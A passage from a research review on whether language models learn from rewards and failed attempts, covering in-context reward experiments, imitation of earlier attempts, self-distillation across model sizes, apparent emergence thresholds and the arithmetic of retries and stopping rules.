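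The model learned almost nothing from failures, and adding them to the successes lowered its score by at least 20 points. Part of the reason failures did not help may be that, at 17% accuracy, a failure provides only about 0.27 bits of information, compared with about 2.5 for a success. This does not explain why adding them did harm. The model may have been copying the wrong answers in its prompt.

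A further experiment kept the model from using its prior knowledge of the categories by replacing their names with arbitrary labels, such as "label" followed by a number. Llama's accuracy on CLINC150 still rose from 0.8% to 27.6% when it learned from its successes, but it did not improve without rewards. Because the reward was the only clue to what the labels meant, this is the clearest evidence that a fairly small model can use rewards.

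Monea and colleagues suggest that models may learn from mistakes only when they reason about them explicitly. Their models answered with a category name and no reasoning, so the experiments do not rule this out.

### Repeated attempts with numerical scores

Self-reflection usually involves retrying the same task. *Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) tested in-context reinforcement learning in that setting. After each attempt, a program added the attempt and its numerical rewards to the prompt. The model was told alternately to try something completely different and to aim for a higher reward.

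In the Game of 24, the model has to combine four numbers using basic arithmetic to make 24. Over 50 attempts per puzzle, GPT-4.1 solved 90% of the puzzles at least once with this method. Reflexion solved 44%, and independent attempts solved 49% even when a check against the true answer picked out any success, so extra attempts alone cannot explain the result. But GPT-4.1 also produced the rewards, by judging after each step whether 24 could still be reached, which makes this a form of intrinsic self-correction.

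In ScienceWorld, a text game of science tasks, the rewards came from the environment. GPT-4.1 mini's average best score over repeated attempts was 88 out of 100, compared with 74 for Reflexion and 75 for independent attempts. But Reflexion did just as well on problems from the Harvard–MIT maths tournament when the model was Phi-4 or Qwen3 32B in its thinking mode.

Song and colleagues also set every reward to zero but kept the attempts, and performance dropped. It was also much lower when they removed the rewards and asked only for something different each time. These results suggest that the rewards mattered, but no experiment flipped them. Setting every reward to zero also marks every attempt as a failure, so it differs from removing the rewards.

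In Qwen3 32B, 29% of the attention heads examined gave more or less weight to a past response depending on its reward, compared with 5% expected by chance. (Attention heads are the components that determine how much each earlier part of the text affects the next word.) The reward evidently affects these heads, but it can do so without much effect on what the model writes.

Another experiment gives stronger evidence of learning. The model had to reproduce the abstracts of papers published after its training data ended, and its reward was the overlap with the real text. The model kept improving over 200 rounds, while independent attempts and Reflexion soon levelled off. Since the abstracts were not in its training data, the model was probably using the scores to improve.

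### Flipped, random and missing rewards on the same task

*Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test for repeated attempts, using ScienceWorld and two sets of programming tasks, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. The reward for a program was the share of unit tests it passed, which is more informative than pass or fail.

Qwen3.5 9B attempted 40 tasks from each of two programming benchmarks, 50 times per task, and 40 ScienceWorld tasks, 10 times per task. Past attempts accumulated in its memory with rewards that were true, flipped, random or missing, depending on the condition. On all three benchmarks, the model did clearly better with true rewards than with resampling, and about as well with random or missing rewards as with true ones. Flipped rewards lowered its programming scores slightly, but the scores stayed well above those from resampling.

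The curves are similar, but the difference between them is uncertain enough that the reward could still have a useful effect. On HumanEval+, scores were 3.7 percentage points higher with true rewards than with missing ones, with a 95% interval from −5.6 to 13.0.

The attempts in memory also differed between conditions, because each run produced its own. Kwon and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which every condition shared the same five past attempts and only the rewards changed. Six models tried 30 tasks from each programming benchmark, for a total of 360 task-model pairs. A pair counted as reward-sensitive if, with true rewards, the model did better than resampling and better than it did with random or flipped rewards.

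| Model | HumanEval+, improved | HumanEval+, reward-sensitive | MBPP+, improved | MBPP+, reward-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 5 of 30 | 1 | 5 of 30 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 of 30 | 1 | 7 of 30 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 11 of 30 | 1 | 8 of 30 | 1 |
| GPT-5 nano | 19 of 30 | 0 | 18 of 30 | 2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 23 of 30 | 1 | 16 of 30 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 18 of 30 | 2 | 14 of 30 | 2 |

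Only 14 of the 360 pairs were reward-sensitive. On HumanEval+, GPT-5 mini improved on 23 tasks and Llama 3.1 8B on 3, but each was reward-sensitive on only one task. The stronger model gained far more from its past attempts but showed no sign of using the rewards more. It may have been better at recognizing what was right in its earlier programs, which it could do without rewards. GPT-5 mini also reasons before it answers, so its training may matter as much as its size.

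The low count is weaker evidence than it looks because many pairs were probably ties, which count as not reward-sensitive. If rewards made no difference and ties never occurred, true rewards would come out best of the three conditions by chance in about a third of the 147 improved pairs, or about 49, but they did so in only 14. A model that solves a task under every condition cannot show any benefit from true rewards, and strong models probably solve tasks under every condition more often. So the experiment can show that most of the gain did not need correct rewards, but it is a poor measure of how much each model could use them.

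Kwon and colleagues also damaged the past attempts themselves. They shuffled the lines of programs, interleaved two programs so the result usually would not run, or inserted a stray word that broke the code. Average scores on MBPP stayed between 0.24 and 0.25, the same as with intact attempts. When the attempts came from a different task, the average fell to 0.12. Fragments of relevant code apparently helped Qwen3.5 9B as much as working programs did. Kwon and colleagues compare this with an older finding that in-context examples can help even when their answers are random.

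### Imitation of earlier attempts

Imitation might explain most of the gain if the reward does not. Kwon and colleagues gave Qwen3.5 9B ten of its own past programs and sampled 500 new ones in each condition. They counted how many new programs had the same structure as one of the ten.

| Contents of the prompt | New programs matching a past one |
|---|---|
| Task only | 16.3% |
| Task and past attempts, no rewards | 34.3% |
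| Task and past attempts, true rewards | 30.5% |
| Same, with every reward set to zero | About 27% |
| Same, with an instruction not to repeat failures | About 30% |
| Task, past attempts and a reflection on them | About 18% |
| Task and a reflection only | About 12% |

The model repeated its earlier programs at a rate of 16.3% when it could not see them. Showing it the programs doubled that rate. Labelling them all as failures or telling the model to try a different direction barely lowered it. When a Reflexion-style summary replaced the programs, the rate fell below 16.3%.

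Adding a reflection while leaving the programs in the prompt also removed most of the extra copying. A written diagnosis may therefore help partly by making the model less likely to repeat what it did before, even if the diagnosis is wrong. This could have contributed to the 8-point gain that Shinn and colleagues found when they added a reflection to a prompt that already contained the failed attempt.

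The reward had a small effect in the expected direction. The next table shows how often the model reproduced the lowest- and highest-scoring of the ten programs.

| Contents of the prompt | Worst program reproduced | Best program reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Past attempts, no rewards | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Past attempts, true rewards | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Same, with that program's reward flipped | 3.0% | 1.6% |
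| True rewards, and a short written thought first | 1.3% | 5.7% |

A low score reduced the extra copying of the worst program by only about a quarter. A high score had a larger effect on copying of the best program, which resembles Monea and colleagues' finding that models learn more from successes than from failures. By comparison, moving the best program to the end of the list raised its copying rate from 3.0% to 13.2%.

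When the model wrote a short thought before answering, it reproduced the best program more than four times as often as the worst, compared with 1.2 times as often without the thought. This fits the suggestion that models need explicit reasoning to learn from mistakes. But Kwon and colleagues did not repeat the test with flipped rewards when the model wrote a thought first, so the model may have relied on its own assessment of the programs instead of the rewards.

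### Do stronger models imitate less?

If stronger models copy their failures less, they could gain more from a second attempt even if they are no better at diagnosing what went wrong. *Feedback That Backfires* measures this copying in small models by separating the effect of having a failed tool call's text in the transcript from the effect of an error message marking it as failed. The text alone accounted for 83% of the increased tendency to repeat the call.

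In the SmolLM2 family, the effect of the failed call's text fell by almost half between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters. The larger models therefore copied less, but they made no better use of the error message, whose effect hardly changed and which made repetition slightly more likely at all three sizes. Replacing the failed call with a short description of the failure removed 76% of the repetition problem, much as summaries did for Qwen3.5 9B. However, these models are tiny by current standards, and error messages give more information than pass or fail feedback.

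Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, tested much stronger models. They put an incorrect solution in the prompt and asked the model to check it and then solve the problem. The solutions came from a few strong open models, so most of the tested models were reading another model's mistake. The table shows accuracy on 13 problems from the 2025 AIME maths competition that those open models solved only some of the time.

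| Model | No earlier solution | One incorrect solution | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 45.7% | 20.2% | 25.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 54.8% | 31.3% | 23.6 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 51.9% | 18.8% | 33.2 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 66.8% | 55.3% | 11.5 |
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% | 5.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2% | 90.4% | 3.8 |

The strongest models lost the least. Larger gpt-oss models lost much less than smaller ones, but size made almost no difference among the Qwen3 models. The small losses for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro could be due to chance, since there were only 13 problems, and they lost nothing on some other sets of problems.

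Cheng and colleagues then told models that the solution was wrong and warned them not to copy it, which is close to pass or fail feedback on a visible attempt. On most benchmarks, the models were still much less accurate than when they started fresh. On the Game of 24, their new answers also stayed closer in structure to the wrong solution than fresh answers did. A model can therefore do worse after seeing an attempt marked as wrong than it would without seeing the attempt at all, and the drop is usually larger for weaker models.

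Models can still repeat earlier attempts when the feedback is precise. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026), models revised text to meet constraints such as an exact length. In 79% to 90% of failed runs, depending on the kind of constraint, the model produced a complete draft identical to an earlier one at least once.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Next attempt | Form of the reward | Effect of removing rewards | Effect of flipping rewards |
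|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monea and colleagues | A new message | Right or wrong, in words | Most or all of the gain lost | Most or all of the gain lost |
| Song and colleagues | The same task | A number, often for each step | Lower scores | Not tested |
| Kwon and colleagues | The same task | One number per attempt | Little change | Little change |

Much of the disagreement probably arises because the model needs the reward on some tasks but not others. In classification with arbitrary labels, past answers are useful only with the reward, because the model cannot otherwise work out which were right. On a repeated programming task, it can find a good idea in its old programs and reuse it, whatever their scores.

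The form of the reward also matters. Song and colleagues scored individual steps in the Game of 24 and ScienceWorld, which left the model less credit assignment to do itself. Kwon and colleagues gave one total per attempt. When they replaced the numbers in ScienceWorld with words such as "failure" and "partial success", flipping the rewards did lower performance. Their finding therefore partly reflects how poorly models use bare numbers.

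Another difference is whether a program filters the attempts before the model sees them. Monea and colleagues got their best results when a program discarded the failures. Kwon and colleagues found that a memory of the highest-scoring attempts worked better than one of the lowest-scoring. In both cases the program uses the reward to choose what the model reads, so the model can improve by imitation alone.

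Models can also use past results to decide whether to attempt a task. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered each model a series of nine coding jobs, about half of which it could solve. The model earned a dollar for each success and lost a dollar for each failure. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline more jobs and made a profit, while GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and roughly broke even. More capable models tended to learn better, although Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. Even the models that earned more learned mainly that they often failed, and became only slightly better at telling which jobs they could do.

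These experiments weaken, but do not rule out, the idea that stronger models gain more from self-reflection by extracting more from the reward. Kwon and colleagues tested only open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters and mid-range commercial models, so very large models remain untested. On programming tasks, the researchers measured whether reflections reduced copying, but not whether they led to better programs. In ScienceWorld, Reflexion did about as well as raw attempts when both used true rewards, but the researchers did not test Reflexion with false ones.

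The closest evidence on false verdicts is the drop in GPT-4's score on MBPP, where the faulty tests it wrote often failed correct programs. That result covers only one model, so it cannot show whether stronger models depend more on the verdict.

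## Gains across model sizes, and whether there is a threshold

Models from one family usually share a design and much of their training, so comparing them is a better test of size than comparing models from different companies. Monea and colleagues tested seven sizes of one family, Qwen2.5, but those models learned mainly from their successes. Most of the evidence on learning from failures across model sizes comes from self-distillation, a training method in which a model learns from the predictions it makes after seeing extra information, such as feedback.

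### How SDPO works

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* introduces a version called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). A model attempts a task, and the environment returns feedback, such as "division by zero" with the line number and the input that caused it. A program adds the feedback to the prompt and runs the same model over the attempt it has already written. The model writes nothing new. At each position it only assigns a probability to every possible next token, now with the feedback in its prompt. The model with the feedback acts as the teacher and the model without it as the student. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's by reducing this loss:

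L(θ) = Σ_t KL( π_θ(· | x, y_<t) ‖ stopgrad[π_θ(· | x, f, y_<t)] )

Here x is the task, f is the feedback, y_<t is the part of the attempt before position t, and π_θ gives the model's probabilities for the next token. The KL divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they match. The stopgrad operator holds the teacher fixed. Without it, training could reduce the loss by making the model ignore the feedback.

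Each possible token v at position t then has its own advantage:

A_t(v) = log [ π_θ(v | x, f, y_<t) / π_θ(v | x, y_<t) ]

A token's advantage is positive if the feedback makes the token more likely and negative if it makes the token less likely. In one example, the task is to write a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and the model writes `list(range(1, n + 1))`. The feedback is "Don't include n." Python's `range` already stops before its end point, so deleting the "+ 1" fixes the program. If the model gave the "+" a probability of 90% before the feedback and 9% after it, that token's advantage is log(0.1), or about −2.3. A token that the feedback doesn't affect gets an advantage of zero. GRPO would give every token in the failed attempt the same negative advantage.

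SDPO resembles self-reflection because the model has to use its own knowledge to find the mistake in its attempt. However, the model never puts the lesson into words, and the improvement ends up in its weights. The model also gets much more than pass or fail feedback, since in the programming experiments the teacher's prompt contains the error output and, if another attempt at the same problem passed, that correct solution.

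Finer credit assignment explains only part of SDPO's lead over GRPO. Averaging the token advantages into one number per attempt made SDPO perform worse, but it still beat GRPO. The rest of the lead probably came from the richer feedback.

### Series in which larger models gained more

The main comparison across model sizes uses Qwen3 models, starting at 0.6 billion parameters, and LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming-contest problems. After 80 training steps, the 8B model scored 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO, up from 27.9% before training. The 0.6B model scored only slightly higher with SDPO than with GRPO.

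With the older Qwen2.5 family, SDPO did better than GRPO at 7B and worse at 1.5B. The two methods performed similarly on a model listed in the paper as Qwen2.5-8B. No such model exists, so this is probably the 3B model. Combining the two methods' advantage estimates worked much better than SDPO alone on Qwen3 0.6B but slightly worse on stronger models, which suggests that the smallest model judged its own tokens less reliably.

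The researchers conclude that accurate retrospection "appears to be emergent with scale". But GRPO learns from pass or fail results, so SDPO's growing lead over GRPO shows that larger models gained more from richer feedback, not that they gained more from pass or fail results alone.

A closer test of pass or fail feedback uses science questions and tool-use tasks, where the environment returns only a score. SDPO uses the model's successful attempts as feedback on its failed ones. Across two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, it averaged 70.2%, compared with 66.6% for GRPO. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) ran both methods on similar tasks with three models. SDPO was slightly ahead on Qwen3 8B and behind on Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B. This fits the trend, although SDPO's feedback includes correct solutions, which give the model far more information than a verdict does.

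*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with demonstrations. In its method, a teacher model is given an expert's answer to the question, and a student model learns to match the teacher's predictions without seeing that answer. On chemistry questions, Qwen2.5 3B did worse with this method than with ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the expert's answers directly. The 7B model did four points better, and the 14B model seven points better. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the trend to larger models' stronger in-context learning. That is plausible, but their models had no failed attempt to diagnose, so the results are better evidence about using good information than about finding the cause of a failure.

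### Predicting the gain before training

If in-context learning explains the trend, a model's response to feedback in its prompt should predict how much it will gain from training. He, Sieber and Saponati (2026), in *A Predictive Law for On-Policy Self-Distillation From World Feedback*, tested this on LiveCodeBench. They measured each model's accuracy before training, with and without the extra information, and called the difference the student–teacher gap. For Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, the best-fitting line was

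final gain = 1.508 × initial gap − 0.016

with accuracies written as fractions. If the extra information raises a model's accuracy by 10 percentage points before training, the line predicts a gain of 13.5 points from training. The fit is very close, with an R² of 0.977 (1 would be perfect).

The gain can exceed the initial gap partly because the teacher improves during training. He and colleagues also measured the gap and the gain with different sampling settings, so the slope has no simple interpretation.

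Four points are not many for a law, since fitting a straight line to them leaves only two degrees of freedom. A further test gives the law some support. He et al. kept the model fixed at Qwen3 8B and varied the extra information, from none to a correct solution with error output. Across six such conditions, the slope was almost the same, at 1.492. For Olmo 3 7B the slope was only 0.663, so the same initial gap led to less than half the gain. Judging from its p-value, that line seems to rest on just three conditions.

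The results suggest that size matters mainly because it affects how well a model can use the information in its prompt. Researchers could measure this ability directly in a small model instead of inferring it from the parameter count. But the extra information in the size series included a correct solution when one was available, so a large gap doesn't necessarily mean the model understood why its attempt had failed.

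Feedback can strongly change what a model writes without making it more correct. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) measured how far the extra information shifted a model's token probabilities, rather than how far it raised accuracy. The size of this shift did not predict whether training would help or harm.

### Series that do not show the same trend

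Li and colleagues also compared self-distillation with GRPO at three model sizes. They gave the self-distillation teacher a reference solution and trained with each method for 50 steps on the same problems. The scores are average accuracies on competition maths and on three programming benchmarks.

| Task | Model | Before training | Self-distillation | GRPO | Self-distillation's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
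| Maths | Qwen3 1.7B | 34.0% | 38.0% | 37.1% | 0.9 |
| Maths | Qwen3 4B | 62.3% | 60.1% | 62.8% | −2.7 |
| Maths | Qwen3 8B | 64.1% | 60.8% | 63.4% | −2.6 |
| Programming | Qwen3 1.7B | 58.8% | 57.5% | 58.8% | −1.3 |
| Programming | Qwen3 4B | 70.6% | 69.8% | 71.4% | −1.6 |
| Programming | Qwen3 8B | 71.3% | 71.9% | 70.5% | 1.4 |

In programming, self-distillation was ahead only on the largest model, as in the SDPO series. In maths it was ahead only on the smallest, and it made the two larger models worse than before training. Most of these differences are small enough to be noise, but the maths results don't fit well with the idea that larger models generally gain more.

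A more serious weakness of the SDPO series is that its programming experiments trained and tested each model on the same problems, as Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* The SDPO researchers withheld only half of each problem's unit tests during training. Adhinarta and colleagues split the problems in half, trained on one half for 200 steps, and tested on both. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

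| Model | Problems used in the test | SDPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Training problems, with withheld unit tests | +18.4 | +20.6 |
| Qwen3 14B | Training problems, with withheld unit tests | +17.2 | +21.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | New problems | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3 14B | New problems | −0.5 | +4.9 |

SDPO greatly improved accuracy on the training problems but did not help with new ones. On the training problems, SDPO was ahead of GRPO at step 80, where the original size series ends, but GRPO overtook it after about 160 steps. The original series may therefore show that larger models learn faster from rich feedback, not that they end up learning more. The 14B model also kept no more of SDPO's early lead than the 8B model did.

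Training and testing on the same problems is a smaller flaw in a study of self-reflection than in one of general reasoning, because Reflexion also retries the task it has just failed. The larger concern is that Qwen3 14B produced fewer distinct solutions per problem after SDPO training than after GRPO. This suggests that SDPO led it to partly memorise programs that passed, which a model can do without understanding its own mistakes.

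### Gains that do not come from the feedback

The gain from self-distillation can grow with model size even when the teacher's extra information contributes nothing. Adhinarta and colleagues showed this for on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), a variant in which the teacher sees a reference solution to a maths problem. In the original experiments, only the teacher used Qwen3's thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering. Their study varied the solution and the thinking mode separately. The table shows the effects on the student's accuracy, in percentage points, when it answered without thinking mode.

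| Model | Turning on the teacher's thinking mode | Replacing the correct solution with one to a different problem |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | +7.6 | +2.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | +22.9 | −0.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | +17.3 | −0.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | +28.9 | −0.2 |

Larger models generally gained more, but almost none of the gain depended on having the right solution. With a thinking teacher, Qwen3 8B rose from 19.3% to 33.1% when the teacher saw the correct solution, and to 44.6% when it saw no solution. The student was learning to imitate the style of reasoning that the model already used in thinking mode. Comparing only the models' scores before and after training would have given the impression that larger models make better use of solutions.

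To find out whether the feedback caused the improvement, researchers have to change the feedback itself, as Kwon and colleagues did with false rewards. The SDPO size series did not include a condition with mismatched solutions or errors.

Results also vary widely among models of the same size. *Rebellious Student* (2026) reports that SDPO reduced the maths score of Qwen3-8B-Base, which has had only the first stage of training, to zero within 20 steps. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026), SDPO raised the fully trained Qwen3 8B's accuracy on one maths competition from 67% to 73%, a much smaller gain than GRPO's, and lowered it on a harder one from 25% to 23%. The two models have the same number of parameters, so the difference in their results came from training.

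Longer tasks may be harder still. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3 8B as an agent that handles customer-service requests and completes tasks across several apps. SDPO could learn from tool outputs and other observations, while GRPO learned from the reward for the whole task. Based on the margins in the paper, SDPO finished 2.3 points behind GRPO on the customer-service benchmark and 7.1 points behind on the app benchmark. A model that can use an error message in a short program may not be able to tell which action in a long series of tool calls decided the outcome.

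Small models can still benefit from self-distillation if the feedback is good enough. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, trained Qwen3 1.7B on difficult maths problems. Its best average accuracy was 19.7% with GRPO, 30.6% when the teacher saw a reference solution, and 35.8% when the teacher saw a critique of the student's own steps. A 32-billion-parameter model with access to the reference solution wrote the critiques, copying the student's correct steps word for word and rewriting the wrong ones.

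The critique concentrated the negative advantages near the mistake. The reference solution spread them over almost the whole attempt, even when the student's answer was correct, because its wording and method differed from the student's. Kara and Ersoy's result is therefore encouraging for small models that get help with diagnosis. But they tested on only 30 problems, and their teacher used thinking mode while the student did not, so part of the lead over GRPO may not come from feedback. This second objection applies less to the difference between the critique and the solution, since the teacher used thinking mode in both conditions.

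Self-distillation is an indirect test of self-reflection, because changing a model's weights can work where adding text about its failures to its prompt does not. In another experiment in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Qwen3 8B had up to 2,750 attempts at each of nine very hard programming problems. It found a solution in 53.2% of runs when SDPO updated its weights between attempts, 41.5% when the attempts were independent, and 35.6% when the accumulated feedback was in its prompt.

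### Why a smooth improvement can look like a threshold

None of these series shows a clear threshold of the kind that Wei and colleagues describe. SDPO was slightly ahead of GRPO on Qwen3 0.6B but behind on Qwen2.5 1.5B, an older model more than twice as large. If there is a threshold, it isn't at a fixed number of parameters.

The model size at which SDPO overtakes GRPO is also a poor way to identify a threshold. Both methods improve with size, so SDPO can overtake GRPO without a sudden change in either. A small model may learn a good deal from feedback with SDPO and still learn less than it would have with GRPO.

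In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue that many apparent jumps in ability as models grow come from the metric. Their main example is GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. If only a completely correct answer counts, small models score near zero and accuracy then rises sharply with size. If the score instead reflects how many tokens are wrong, the same answers show steady improvement. The researchers also found that small models did better than chance once the test had enough questions to detect rare successes. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics.

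This criticism applies to self-reflection because a repair counts only if the whole next attempt passes. A model might find and fix one bug but still fail because of a second. Its repair rate would be the same as if it had found neither bug.

The effect is stronger because a repair through reflection multiplies the chances of finding the cause, stating a usable lesson and acting on it. Suppose each stage improves by the same amount from one model to the next:

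| Chance of success at each stage | Chance that all three succeed | Expected repairs in 50 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3³ ≈ 0.03 | 1.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.6³ ≈ 0.22 | 10.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 | 36.5 |

Each stage improves by 0.3 both times, but the overall chance of a repair rises by 19 percentage points and then by 51. The weakest model has about a one-in-four chance of repairing none of 50 failures. A researcher who tested only the weakest and strongest models could easily conclude that only the strongest had the ability.

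Some retries would pass even without a correct diagnosis, which complicates this comparison. Suppose the three models would pass 10%, 30% and 50% of their retries this way, since stronger models are more likely to succeed on a fresh attempt. The three stages then add only about 2, 15 and 36 percentage points to their repair rates, respectively. The increases from one model to the next are much more even than before, so the apparent threshold depends partly on whether researchers subtract the repairs that would have happened anyway.

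Steady progress at each stage could explain a jump, but one stage could also have a threshold of its own, as Vicuna-13B's trouble using even correct feedback suggests. A jump with a gradual cause can still matter in practice, because a user who needs a working program gets little from one that almost works.

Later work suggests that the choice of metric does not explain every case. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tracked models of several sizes throughout their initial training. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until a model's error in predicting text fell below a certain level, and then rose, under both continuous and all-or-nothing metrics. Models with the same prediction error performed about equally well whatever their size, and a smaller model could reach the same level by training on more text.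 A threshold of this kind would depend on how strong a model is, and on its size only to the extent that size makes it stronger.

To find out whether self-reflection has such a threshold, researchers would have to measure each stage separately in many models from one family. So far they have done this mainly for finding errors, where Qwen2.5 models improved fairly gradually with size on ProcessBench and hardly at all on Hard2Verify.

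### Frontier models

The strongest models of 2026 are the natural place to look for a large advantage, but most tests of how they learn across attempts give them more than pass or fail feedback. *Agent Plasticity*, for example, gives them move ratings. Barkan and colleagues told models little more than whether they had succeeded at each coding job, but never had them repair a failed one.

*DecompGym* comes closer with GPT-6 Luna, which mostly had to work from failures that came with no explanation and did not benefit from reflection. But plain retrying left only five of the 81 problems unsolved, so even perfect reflection could have raised Luna's score by only about six percentage points. A useful test of frontier models would need tasks that they still fail after several independent attempts.

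## Extra attempts and stopping rules

A model that retries every task it fails will solve more tasks even if it learns nothing from its failures. It also needs to stop at the right time, because further revision can spoil an answer that was already right. Pass or fail feedback signals both when to retry and when to stop, and a simple before-and-after comparison includes both effects in the measured gain from reflection.

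### What a second attempt adds

If a model passes a task with probability p on each independent attempt, a second attempt adds p(1 − p) to its success rate, which is the probability that it fails the first attempt and passes the second. With k attempts, the success rate is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Chance of passing one attempt | Points added by a second attempt | Share of failures the second attempt fixes | Points added by five more attempts |
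|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10% | 37 |
| 50% | 25 | 50% | 48 |
| 90% | 9 | 90% | 10 |

Even without reflection, the 50% model would gain almost three times as many points from a second attempt as the 10% model. It would also gain more than the 90% model, so the stronger model doesn't always gain more. The pass rate that gives the largest gain depends on the number of attempts. It is 50% with two attempts and about 30% with six.

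Repair rates avoid the ceiling on percentage-point gains, but they favor stronger models. If each retry is an independent sample, the repair rate equals p, the chance of passing on a single attempt, so a stronger model has a higher repair rate even without reflecting. A repair rate that rises with model strength is therefore weak evidence of better reflection unless the same models were also tested on retries without reflection.

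### Tasks of unequal difficulty

The table assumes that every task is equally hard for the model. If p_i is the chance of passing task i, and p̄ is the average over all tasks, a second attempt adds on average

mean of p_i(1 − p_i) = p̄(1 − p̄) − Var(p_i)

At the same overall accuracy, a retry adds less when tasks differ more in difficulty. If a model passes half its attempts overall, a second attempt adds 25 percentage points when every task has a 50% chance of success, 9 points when half the tasks have a 90% chance and the rest have a 10% chance, and nothing when the model always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest. Overall accuracy overstates the gain from a retry because the tasks that remain after a first attempt are mostly the hard ones.

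Extra attempts can solve far fewer questions than the first-attempt success rate suggests. Bai and colleagues gave an agent running on GPT-4o-mini five attempts at each of 100 HotPotQA questions, with no memory between attempts. It answered 36 correctly on the first attempt and 50 within five. If it had had a 36% chance on every question on each attempt, it would have answered about 89 within five.

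The benefit of extra attempts also depends on how much the model's answers vary. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into choosing each word. At a temperature of zero, a model given the same prompt produces nearly the same answer each time, so almost every p_i is close to 0 or 1 and a plain retry rarely helps. Researchers therefore have to run the retries to measure the effect of extra attempts, because they can't work it out from the model's accuracy.

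### How a stopping rule raises accuracy

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, describe repeated revision with two numbers. CL, the confidence level, is the chance that a model keeps a right answer when it revises. CS, the critique score, is the chance that it fixes a wrong one. After each round,

next accuracy = accuracy × CL + (1 − accuracy) × CS

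Yang and colleagues show the model only its latest answer in each round, and treat CL and CS as constant. Accuracy then approaches CS / (1 − CL + CS), whatever its starting value, and each round multiplies its distance from that limit by CL − CS.

With a CL of 0.95 and a CS of 0.2, accuracy approaches a limit of 80%. A model that starts at 60% rises to 65% after one round and about 69% after two. A model that starts at 90% falls to 87.5% and then to about 86%. Both models fix the same share of their wrong answers, but the second has more right answers to lose.

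A reliable pass signal sets CL to 1, because the program stops as soon as an answer passes. Measured accuracy then cannot fall, and after t rounds it is

1 − (1 − CS)^t × (1 − starting accuracy)

After one round, the first model now reaches 68% instead of 65%, and the second reaches 92% instead of 87.5%. The pass signal therefore adds 3 points for the weaker model and 4.5 for the stronger one, without either model having to diagnose anything. This gain equals accuracy × (1 − CL), so if two models are equally likely to spoil a right answer, the stronger one gains more from being stopped because it has more right answers to spoil.

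Resampling a single task fits the same formula, with CL and CS both equal to p. Without a pass signal, accuracy stays at p however many times the model tries, but with the signal, the first retry adds p(1 − p), as before.

Yang and colleagues tested the formula on eight models and eight benchmarks by asking each question again. Predictions from a single round closely matched the results of five. When they set Llama 3 8B's starting accuracy to values between 0% and 100%, its final accuracy was about the same each time. The formula also fitted when they simulated a perfect pass signal.

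A constant CS becomes less plausible over many rounds with a pass signal, because the easier tasks drop out and the hard ones stay. If CS did stay constant, the formula would imply that any model with a CS above zero eventually solves every task. Reflexion also carries its notes from one attempt to the next, which may change its chance of a repair.

### Revision with and without the right answers

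GPT-3.5's maths results with and without answer labels come from a comparison by Huang and colleagues that covers two models and three benchmarks.

| Model | Benchmark | First answer | Up to two rounds, stopped by labels | Two rounds without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Grade-school maths | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | HotPotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
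| GPT-4 | Grade-school maths | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4 | HotPotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

Every score rose with labels and fell without them. The largest fall was on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, where GPT-3.5's score dropped from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often look relevant, so asking the model to find problems pushes it towards one of them. With labels, switching answers helped because the model only switched when it was wrong.

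GPT-4 did not consistently make better use of the labels than GPT-3.5. It repaired 20% of its HotPotQA failures, compared with 4% for GPT-3.5, but only 19% of its CommonSenseQA failures, compared with 57%. On the maths problems it repaired 44% of its failures, compared with 35%, but that was only four of nine failures, because Huang and colleagues ran GPT-4 on a sample of 200.

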